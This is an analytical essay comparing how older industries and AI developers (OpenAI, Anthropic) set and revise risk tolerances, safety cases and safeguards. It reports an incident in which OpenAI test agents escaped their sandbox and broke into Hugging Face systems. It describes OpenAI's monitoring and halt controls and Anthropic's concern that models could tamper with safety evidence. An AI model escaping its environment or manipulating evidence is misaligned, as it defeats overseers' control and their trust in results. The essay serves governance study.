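Outsiders can't check a forecast as they can check a test score. Given the same data, a cautious company can declare a threshold met before it has proof, while a less cautious one can say it expects slower progress. A developer could limit this freedom by publishing its forecasting method beforehand, along with a date by which it will compare the forecast with the results. It would also have to accept some false alarms. If the invented developer began work at 40 percent and progress then stalled, it would have paid for safeguards it did not yet need.

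### A safety case for a training run

A safety case sets out the argument that all these steps together keep the risk below the limit, so that someone can check it. For the model that scores 80 percent, the main claim would be that the yearly chance of a weapons attack killing 1,000 or more people is below 1 in 40,000. Supporting claims would cover the risk without safeguards, the strength of the filters and the chance of theft, each with its evidence and an explanation of why that evidence is sufficient.

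Feakins and colleagues find that AI safety cases sometimes leave out the reasons why the evidence supports a claim. One published template presents evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge in complex ways at each level, which makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

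The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave well, how it isolates the model from other systems, and how it monitors the model during the run. 卜 describes the next steps in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice president of research, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

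Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and the senior leader responsible for the run answers for it in performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting these practices into effect when it published them.

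Individual vetoes are a clear improvement on a group that only advises, because the most cautious reviewer decides. But all the reviewers work for the company, and a veto is easier to use with a stated limit. If a reviewer estimates the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 5,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000, the reviewer can cite the limit as grounds for stopping. With no limit, the reviewer must also persuade colleagues that 1 in 5,000 is too high while an expensive training run is on hold.

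Feakins and colleagues would probably object that a safety case for one stage of training is too narrow. They criticize proposals for a separate safety case for each stage because decisions at one stage affect the risk at others. For example, a safety case that begins with reinforcement learning may not cover weapons-related material in the model's earlier training data.

Anthropic also warns that once AI systems can automate research, they may do much of the analysis behind a safety case and may be able to manipulate the evidence. It therefore recommends very high standards of evidence at that point, including careful analysis of whether the models have tampered with key results.

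### Faults and how they show

Anyone reviewing a developer's rules can look for these faults:

- The limit has no unit. Two readers then calculate different totals from it. If 1 in 10,000 applies to each release and the developer makes five releases a year, the yearly risk could be 1 in 2,000.
- The limit leaves no share for other developers. The company calls its figure acceptable to the public but does not state how many companies it assumed or what their combined risk would be.
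- The developer set the threshold after the test. The threshold has a later date than the results, or it sits just above the newest model's score with no scenario to explain why.
- The developer has spent its margin twice. The safety case cites the same tenfold margin to excuse different weaknesses, such as a fourfold uncertainty about the number of attackers and a fivefold uncertainty about the filters. Together these could make the risk 20 times the estimate.
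- No one can say no. Everyone who might object has only an advisory role or reports to the person who wants the release, and the company has no record of a run or release that an objection delayed.

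## How older industries revised their tolerances after accidents

A developer's rules for training and release depend on estimates, and an accident can show that an estimate was wrong. Older industries have often revised what they accept after such accidents. A revision can change the numerical limit, the harms it counts, the method of estimating risk, the required safeguards, or who decides. After a fatal overdose, for example, the regulator of the imaginary dosing system could lower its limit of one in a million, count lasting injuries as well as deaths, or require estimates to be based on hospital records instead of simulated requests. It could also make the dose cap compulsory or stop letting the maker judge its own evidence. Any of these changes can alter how much risk patients bear, although only the lower limit looks like a stricter tolerance.

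### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear regulators worked for decades without a numerical limit on accident risk. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) told Congress that designers should reduce the probability of dangerous accidents to "an acceptable minimum", but did not say what that was. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, notes that officials never quantified the risk they were implicitly accepting. Until 1975 they had no method for doing so. Engineers did suggest limits, and in 1973 the AEC's own staff proposed that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation, but this did not become policy.

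In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Within two months the advisory committee on reactor safety of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended numerical safety goals. Two inquiries into the accident also urged the NRC to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. The NRC adopted a final policy on safety goals in August 1986.

The policy states two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives support these goals:

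- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 puts these limits at 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per year. Those figures imply that other accidents kill about one American in 2,000 each year and cancer about one in 500.

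Both objectives limit individual risk, although one of the goals concerns society. The advisory committee pointed out that the cancer limit does not depend on how many people live nearby. At 2 in a million per year, a plant with 1,000 neighbors could cause one death in 500 years, while a plant with a million neighbors could cause two deaths every year.

The NRC used the objectives to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough. It did not make them a condition of any plant's license, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. For everyday decisions, its staff used a benchmark of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to the reactor core, which engineers can estimate more easily. The policy also included a guideline that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of operation, but it did not define a large release.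 After years of work, the staff concluded that any definition would make this guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the 0.1 percent objectives, and in 1993 the NRC let them stop trying to define the term.

Later accidents raised the question of which harms to count. NRC staff wrote in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much contaminated land could harm a society. The NRC's two objectives count only deaths, so a reactor accident that emptied a city without killing anyone would not count against either of them. The NRC considered the matter again after the Fukushima accident of 2011, but decided to improve its guidance on cost-benefit analysis rather than change the policy. The policy, which set numerical objectives for the first time after Three Mile Island, has not changed since 1986, even though Chernobyl and Fukushima were far worse accidents.

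### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 men on board and two men on a rescue vessel, according to FABIG's *Piper Alpha Platform, North Sea, UK, 06 July 1988*. Britain's Department of Energy had regulated offshore safety largely through detailed rules about what a platform must have.

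A public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations in 1990. The government moved offshore safety to HSE the following year, and from 1992 operators had to submit a safety case for each installation. Cullen recommended that no new platform start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case (Hansard, 1990). Mansfield (1992) also describes a move from prescriptive rules to goal-setting ones, which give the operator an aim and leave it to show how it will achieve it.

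Pape (1992) explains that uncertainty and confusion in Piper Alpha's accommodation block led to many deaths. Cullen therefore wanted every platform to have a temporary refuge, where people could gather safely while they decided whether to leave, fight the fire or wait. The passage on refuges in *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1992) requires operators to describe their arrangements but sets no limit on how often a refuge may fail. Inspectors regard the risk of losing the refuge as intolerable if it is above about 1 in 1,000 per year.

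HSE tells inspectors in *Temporary Refuge Impairment Frequency (TRIF) for Normally Unattended Installations (NUI)* that some operators and their consultants got around the limit of once in 1,000 years by changing the unit. Suppose fire or gas would make a refuge unusable once in 200 years, five times the limit, and crews are on the platform for 10 percent of the year. Multiplying the two figures gives 1 in 2,000, which appears to be within the limit if the operator still labels it "per year". HSE accepts this adjustment for individual risk, because a worker who is ashore is in no danger from the platform. It rejects it for the refuge, because the limit is on how often the refuge fails, whether or not anyone is there. It also tells inspectors not to accept a lower recalculated figure without a justification.

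The Piper Alpha disaster changed who makes safety decisions, what safeguards a platform needs, and how operators demonstrate safety. The refuge limit was one part of that change. Like the NRC's benchmark for core damage, it applies to an event that comes before the deaths and whose likelihood engineers can estimate more easily.

### Hip implants after the metal-on-metal failures

In 2000 Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, recommended hip implants for which no more than 10 percent of patients needed a repeat operation within ten years. *Total hip replacement and NICE* calls some earlier design changes disastrous and names the 3M Capital hip as the best-known failure.

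NICE also accepted three-year results if they were consistent with the ten-year benchmark. Surgeons could therefore use a new design long before anyone knew how long it would last. Some metal-on-metal hips, in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket, later failed far more often than expected, and trials had provided little evidence of this beforehand. According to NICE's *Evidence and interpretation*, three trials compared total hip replacement with resurfacing, which caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. The trials followed a total of 422 patients for one to six years, and only one measured the risk of revision.

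In February 2014, NICE (2014) lowered its limit on the share of hip replacements needing revision within ten years from 10 percent to 5 percent. The implant failures may not have been the main reason. When NICE proposed the change, its director of technology evaluation said "we now have more information about how long artificial joints can last", as Healio (2013) reported. By then, Britain's joint registry held hundreds of thousands of records, and four of the five common types of hip replacement that researchers examined had ten-year revision rates of 4 percent or less.

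NICE based its limit on what good implants could already do, not on how much risk patients would accept. This approach works well for a mature product with many competing designs and long track records, but it would have been impossible in the first years of hip surgery, when nobody knew what a good design could achieve.

The new limit still allows "projected rates", because requiring ten years of results would keep every new implant off the market for a decade. The health service accepts this uncertainty only for a limited time, and makers must submit further results on a schedule. Under the system that NICE's *Implementation* describes, an expert panel rates each implant as its record grows. A maker whose product passes the three-year stage has three years to submit five-year results, and the product can lose its registration if it does not progress.

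### The 737 MAX estimate

Aviation already had its standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours when a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Faulty sensor readings had caused a flight-control system to push the aircraft's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a warning to pilots on November 7. In an analysis completed on December 3, the FAA projected that if nobody corrected the flaw, there would be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet that would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft, FlightGlobal reports. The estimated death toll was 2,920.9, according to Gizmodo Australia.

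If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet would fly 432 million hours. Fifteen crashes in that time would mean one every 29 million hours, roughly 35 times the rate the standard allows. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying. It later said it had used the analysis to validate its decision to warn pilots, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019).

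The FAA's estimate was probably far too low. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the agency expected 99 of 100 crews to respond correctly to a confusing set of alarms within ten seconds. If ten crews in 100 failed instead of one, the same calculation would give about 150 crashes. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying at the time, so at the FAA's projected rate, and with the same 30-year life, the chance of another such crash in the following 14 weeks was only about 1 percent. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA then made a second assessment and grounded the fleet.

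The FAA's risk estimate for the Boeing 737 Max exceeded its limit for approving new designs, but exceeding that limit did not automatically ground aircraft already in service. PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* reports that FAA Administrator Stephen Dickson declined to call the delay in grounding the plane a mistake, though he told Congress that the decision "did not achieve the result that it needed to achieve".

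In August 2024 the FAA issued a rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), on how manufacturers must analyze failures in systems such as flight controls, particularly latent failures, which nobody notices until something else breaks. Suppose a main valve fails once in a million hours, and its backup has a hidden fault on one flight in 1,000. Both fail together once in a billion hours, which meets the standard on average. But on flights where the backup is already broken, one more failure would cause a crash, and the risk is 1,000 times the average. Sofema Online's *Consideration Reference Notice of Proposed Change to FAA* explains that the FAA's proposal would require manufacturers to limit the likelihood of catastrophes from such pairs of failures.

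This rule did not result from the MAX crashes alone. European regulators had adopted recommendations from the same working group in 2003 (NIST, 2024), and the FAA had already been imposing similar requirements case by case. The rule changed the method of assessment but kept the standard of one in a billion.

### Insurers after Andrew, September 11 and NotPetya

Before Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992, insurers used the premiums they collected to estimate how much a storm could cost them. PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016) reports that they believed no hurricane on the American coast could cost the industry more than $7 billion. Premiums are a poor guide to how much an insurer could lose. If an insurer covers 10,000 houses worth $100,000 each and cuts its prices by 20 percent, its estimated loss falls by 20 percent, although the houses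 are still worth $1 billion.

Hurricane Andrew cost insurers about $15.5 billion, and 11 of them became insolvent, according to Insurance & Technology. Within hours of landfall, a modeling firm had estimated losses as high as $13 billion. Churney and Ma (2012), who worked at the firm, recall that the industry was skeptical.

Clark argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew's damage should have surprised nobody. Hurricane Hugo had been almost as strong in 1989 but had cost only $4 billion, because its worst winds hit a thinly populated part of South Carolina. The same winds over an area with four times as much insured property would have cost about $16 billion. Insurers had used the small loss to judge hurricane risk, even though it mostly reflected where Hugo had landed.

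Catastrophe models correct this mistake by simulating many possible storms, including some worse than any on record, and calculating the damage each would do to the buildings an insurer covers today. Business Insurance (2012) quotes a modeler who says such models were "almost an academic exercise" before Andrew and a "must-have" afterwards. Insurers also began to set hurricane deductibles as a percentage of a property's insured value. At 2 percent, the owner of a $400,000 house pays the first $8,000 of damage, and that amount rises as the house gains value. In 1993 Florida created a state fund that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses. Insurance Journal's *25 Years Later* (2017) reports that the fund had $17.6 billion available by 2017.

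Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers generally covered terrorism under ordinary commercial policies without charging for it separately. Afterward, many began to exclude it. The risk was hard to model because there was no long record of similar attacks, and attackers can change their targets in response to precautions. In 2002 Congress required insurers to offer terrorism cover and promised that the government would share very large losses, which shifted part of the risk to taxpayers.

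After the NotPetya attack of 2017, insurers mainly revised which harms they covered. Merck and its insurers disputed for years whether war exclusions applied to the attack, which Western governments blamed on Russia's military. From March 2023, Lloyd's of London required its insurers to exclude from dedicated cyber policies state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. This exclusion leaves out the largest harms, whereas a severity floor in an AI framework leaves out the smaller ones.

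### What changed and what stayed the same

| Event | Position before | Position after | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | "an acceptable minimum" | at most 0.1 percent of other risks of death | first number, method |
| Piper Alpha | detailed rules under the Department of Energy | safety cases under HSE, with a limit on losing the refuge | decider, safeguards, method, first number for the refuge |
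| Metal-on-metal hips | 10 percent revisions at ten years | 5 percent | number |
| 737 MAX crashes | one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours | the same, with closer analysis of hidden faults | method |
| Hurricane Andrew | worst loss of $7 billion, judged from premiums | losses from simulated storms | method, policy terms |
| September 11 | terrorism covered in ordinary policies | exclusions, then a federal backstop | harm covered, who pays |
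| NotPetya | war exclusions of uncertain scope | exclusions for some state-backed attacks | harm covered |

The hip benchmark is the only case here in which a stricter limit replaced an existing one. Insurers abandoned their $7 billion figure, but that was an estimate of the worst loss, not a limit on the loss they would accept. Organizations changed their methods more often than their numbers. Offshore oil was the only industry that completely changed who decides what risk is acceptable. These are well-known cases, not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often regulators respond to accidents.

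In most of these cases, specialists had worked out the new approach before the accident, and the accident made people willing to adopt it. Engineers had proposed numerical limits for reactors by 1967, catastrophe models existed before Hurricane Andrew, and Europe had its rules on aircraft systems 15 years before the Lion Air crash. Barrell (1992), then head of HSE's offshore division, wrote in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that it often takes a major accident to focus attention on the shortcomings of existing controls.

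Tolerances can also loosen without an accident. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop its rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", which is similar to Britain's ALARP, while keeping its dose limits unchanged. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) connects the proposal to a presidential order meant to speed up reactor building. The NRC would require stricter protection as doses approach the limits, and its chairman said it was only removing ambiguity. But a plant that had kept doses at a tenth of the limit could let them rise several times over and still comply, a change that someone checking only the limits would miss.

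### Does the last accident count for too much?

Rules written after a disaster may suit that disaster better than the next one. About a third of Cullen's recommendations concerned evacuation, escape and rescue, which had failed on Piper Alpha. Public anger can also push a regulator to spend heavily on preventing a repeat and give less attention to a more likely danger.

An accident is evidence about the level of risk, so ignoring it would be a mistake. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that a plant will have a serious accident only once in 10,000 years, and allow a 10 percent chance that the true figure is once in 100 years. If an accident happens in the first year, the probability that the worse figure is right rises to about 92 percent. The evidence is weaker if the accident happened at one of 1,000 similar plants, because even at the lower rate such a group would have an accident about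 once a decade.

Insurers who gave too much weight to Hurricane Hugo became complacent, which shows that the latest event can lead people to underestimate risk as well as overestimate it. Changing the method protects against this better than changing the number, because a model that simulates thousands of storms does not depend on where the last one landed. A regulator can also test a new limit before adopting it. During a two-year trial that began in 1983, NRC staff compared the proposed goals with several earlier decisions and found the decisions generally consistent with the goals, though the result depended on how they treated the uncertainties.

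## How AI companies revised their thresholds and safeguards

AI companies can revise their safety rules quickly because they write them themselves. Anthropic published eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework for the second time. By comparison, American nuclear regulators have kept the same safety goals since 1986.

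None of the AI companies has stated a maximum probability of disaster, so outsiders can't judge a revision by comparing the old limit with the new one. A better test is whether the new rules would allow a model that the old rules would have stopped.

### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy or improve itself. OpenAI rated each danger as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI could release a model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if every such rating was high or below.

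OpenAI's ratings described a model's abilities instead of the probability of harm. The company called its early thresholds speculative, but under its rules it could not sell a model that remained "high" after safeguards, regardless of the model's benefits or what rivals were selling.

The weakness was in the second rating, which OpenAI produced by rerunning the same tests on the model with safeguards. A model that could answer 200 questions about weapons but was trained to refuse them all would do badly on the repeated test and get a low risk rating, even if a simple jailbreak could make it answer every question. OpenAI later called this approach flawed.

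### The 2025 revision

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It gave four reasons: its models were close to posing severe risks, more frequent releases called for faster tests, more companies were building frontier models, and it had learned from experience. No accident prompted the revision. The new version reduced the four levels to two, High and Critical. A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it is released, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development.

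Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, describe this as a loosening, since OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model rated above medium risk. But the old limit applied after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a very capable model if its safeguards brought the rating down. The larger change was that OpenAI used to decide whether safeguards were good enough by a test result, and now relies on the judgment of its Safety Advisory Group and leadership. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, welcomes its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. It objects that OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that safeguards work, and so commits itself to little.

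OpenAI also changed its thresholds, making some stricter and others looser. In 2023, a model reached the critical level for cyberattacks if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Since 2025, it has been enough to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is stricter because a model can reach that threshold sooner. A model that could survive and copy itself on the open internet also counted as critical in 2023, but OpenAI loosened this rule by moving the ability to a list of research topics that carries no duty to halt development.

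OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The 2023 rules barred it from releasing a model that, after safeguards, was still as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a whole country. The same model would not reach any threshold in the 2025 framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. It said it would rely on its rules for users, including limits on political campaigning, and on investigations of misuse.

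Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named defended it, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and harder to define than help with a chemical attack. Both points can be true, but the difficulty of measuring persuasion is a poor reason to accept more risk from it.

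European rules later brought the subject partly back. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to consider harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's Governance Framework covers it, though still without tiers or a limit.

### If a rival releases first

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) permits this only if the company rigorously confirms that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledges that it is adjusting its requirements, judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

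If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 percent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 50 percent, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60 percent and still be more protective than the rival. The share of attempts that succeed against OpenAI's safeguards would then rise from 5 to 40 percent. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this. OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase in that risk, and if the rival's model is freely available, almost any increase may look small.

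Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the new version by warning that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime OpenAI critic, said the company was signaling that none of its statements on safety were "carved in stone". The clause makes OpenAI's tolerance for risk depend partly on its least careful competitor, although it also obliges OpenAI to say so if it relaxes its safeguards, which a company under pressure might do anyway. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it explained the release of Astra, its first Critical model, in 2026.

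### The Hugging Face breach

In mid-2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment onto the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody was monitoring the model involved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

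OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal use of frontier models and the largest reinforcement learning runs. Similarly, the 2025 framework required safeguards against misalignment for models with High cyber ability before "large-scale internal deployment", a term that does not clearly include test runs. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the company had accepted a risk in its internal work that it did not accept in customers' use of its products.

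OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by first stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then restored this work piece by piece under stricter controls. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It began putting more than one barrier between risky work and the internet, so that a single failure would not let a model out.

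In OpenAI's new monitoring, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (piece of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If a critical security boundary may have been crossed, staff must pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so an agent could keep working for about an hour after the problem is detected.

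OpenAI says that running its monitors takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as running the models they monitor. This percentage applies only to the monitored work, although Constantin describes it as a fifth of the machine. If the monitored work were a quarter of the company's computing, monitoring would add 5 percent to the total. An ALARP assessment requires a figure like this, but it also requires an estimate of how much harm the safeguard prevents, which OpenAI has not published.

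By November OpenAI had tightened its controls again. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, stops the work automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem.

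The breach also drew attention to who inside OpenAI was responsible for these risks. The 2023 framework assigned the technical work to a dedicated Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it and says that research leaders for each danger report to its head of safety. In both accounts, each danger has its own leader, which could work well for that danger but makes it easier to miss a risk that falls between dangers, as the breach arguably did.

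### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On August 7, while still repairing its test environments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that another model, the upcoming Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

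On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first of its kind. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The 2025 wording may have mattered, because success against a few well-protected systems is good evidence that a model can attack "many" of them, but much weaker evidence that it can attack all software, which the 2023 definition required. The other route to the Critical level, planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal, had not changed.

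OpenAI followed its framework only loosely. For a Critical model, the framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some training but continued smaller runs under tighter controls. It restarted its large run on August 28, four days before it announced the Critical rating. The company can argue that it had specified adequate safeguards by then. But it had published detailed security requirements only for High models, so outsiders had no Critical standard to compare those safeguards with.

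OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On August 18, after it had begun to suspect that Astra was Critical, it promised an update, but it released the model in September under the old text. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version.

When OpenAI released Astra, it at first let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. It planned to widen access for defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered risky and gave the public product monitors that could stop a task. It accepted some disruption to ordinary users in return. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

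In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. The share of requests not refused fell nearly fivefold, from 41 percent to 8.5 percent. Whether the risk also fell depends on how much more damage Astra could do. If each successful misuse of Astra were ten times as harmful, and attackers tried equally often, the expected harm after this layer of protection would be about twice as high as before. Other layers, such as the limits on access, could reduce it.

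OpenAI was also relying more on monitoring. At the same time, the model's written reasoning became harder to monitor, as InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes.

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase it had also used in 2025. It added many safeguards in 2026, which probably made its models safer than they would otherwise have been. OpenAI did not say how much risk remained or how much was acceptable.

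### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic started with a stronger promise. In its 2023 policy, it matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and committed to pause if a model was about to reach a capability level before the matching safeguards were ready. According to GovAI, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic did not define "acceptable" with a number, but the promise meant that it would stop at some level of risk.

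The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and more capable AI could help to prevent it. A footnote in the second version widened this exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the American government to regulate the risk.

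The policy changed seven times between its publication and the end of May 2026:

| Version | Reason given | Main change | Effect on accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | a year of experience | tests every six months instead of three; wider exception for rivals' conduct | higher |
| 2.1, March 2025 | to clarify which abilities need more safeguards | new threshold for helping state weapons programs | probably lower |
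| 2.2, May 2025 | none on the policy page | security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | higher |
| 3.0, February 2026 | unclear test results, slow governments, the difficulty of acting alone | end of the promise to pause; regular risk reports | higher in principle |
| 3.1, April 2026 | readers' comments | clearer threshold for automated AI research | little change |
| 3.2, April 2026 | none on the policy page | more power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews | little change |
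| 3.3, May 2026 | to track the danger better | revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | unclear |

Version 2.0 followed a review in which Anthropic checked its own compliance and published the failures. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the interval between tests so that staff would not rush them. That aim is reasonable, but a dangerous new ability could also go unnoticed for longer.

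Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy raised the accepted risk through a small edit that made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. The standard is meant to prevent model theft, and the only insiders it did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It did so in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to its models, so a reader who saw only the announcement of stronger safeguards would have missed the change.

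### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In explaining version 3.0, Anthropic reported that the old policy had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse, and other developers had adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but this mostly did not happen.

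One reason was that the test results were unclear. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

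Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet its future requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but it said this would have defeated the purpose.

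Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic remains committed to its existing ASL-3 protections. It now only recommends that developers protect against theft by states and, at the highest thresholds, make strong arguments for safety. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, though it says the goals are not hard commitments. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar.

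Suppose Anthropic privately accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe and found that its newest model posed a 1 in 1,000 chance. Under the old policy, it should have paused unless the exception for rivals applied. Under the new one, it could publish the finding, argue that the benefits justify the risk, and continue. The February change raised the level of risk at which the company might still go ahead, but it did not increase the risk from models already in use, because Anthropic did not remove any existing safeguard.

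The timing of one threshold change invites suspicion. Under the old policy, a model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher at Anthropic would have required an "affirmative case", a written argument that the company had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that this was becoming difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the commitment to write an affirmative case. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which cover some of the same material. But a company that raises a threshold as its models approach it still needs to give a specific reason.

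### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Critics say that Anthropic let people believe it would stop and then withdrew the promise when stopping became a real possibility. GovAI's analysts, who largely accept the company's reasons, agree that it gave the impression of a binding commitment and didn't correct that impression. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. A pause would have been convincing evidence that Anthropic considered the danger serious, because it would have required a sacrifice. A report that the risk is too high is much easier to ignore if the company publishing it does not pause.

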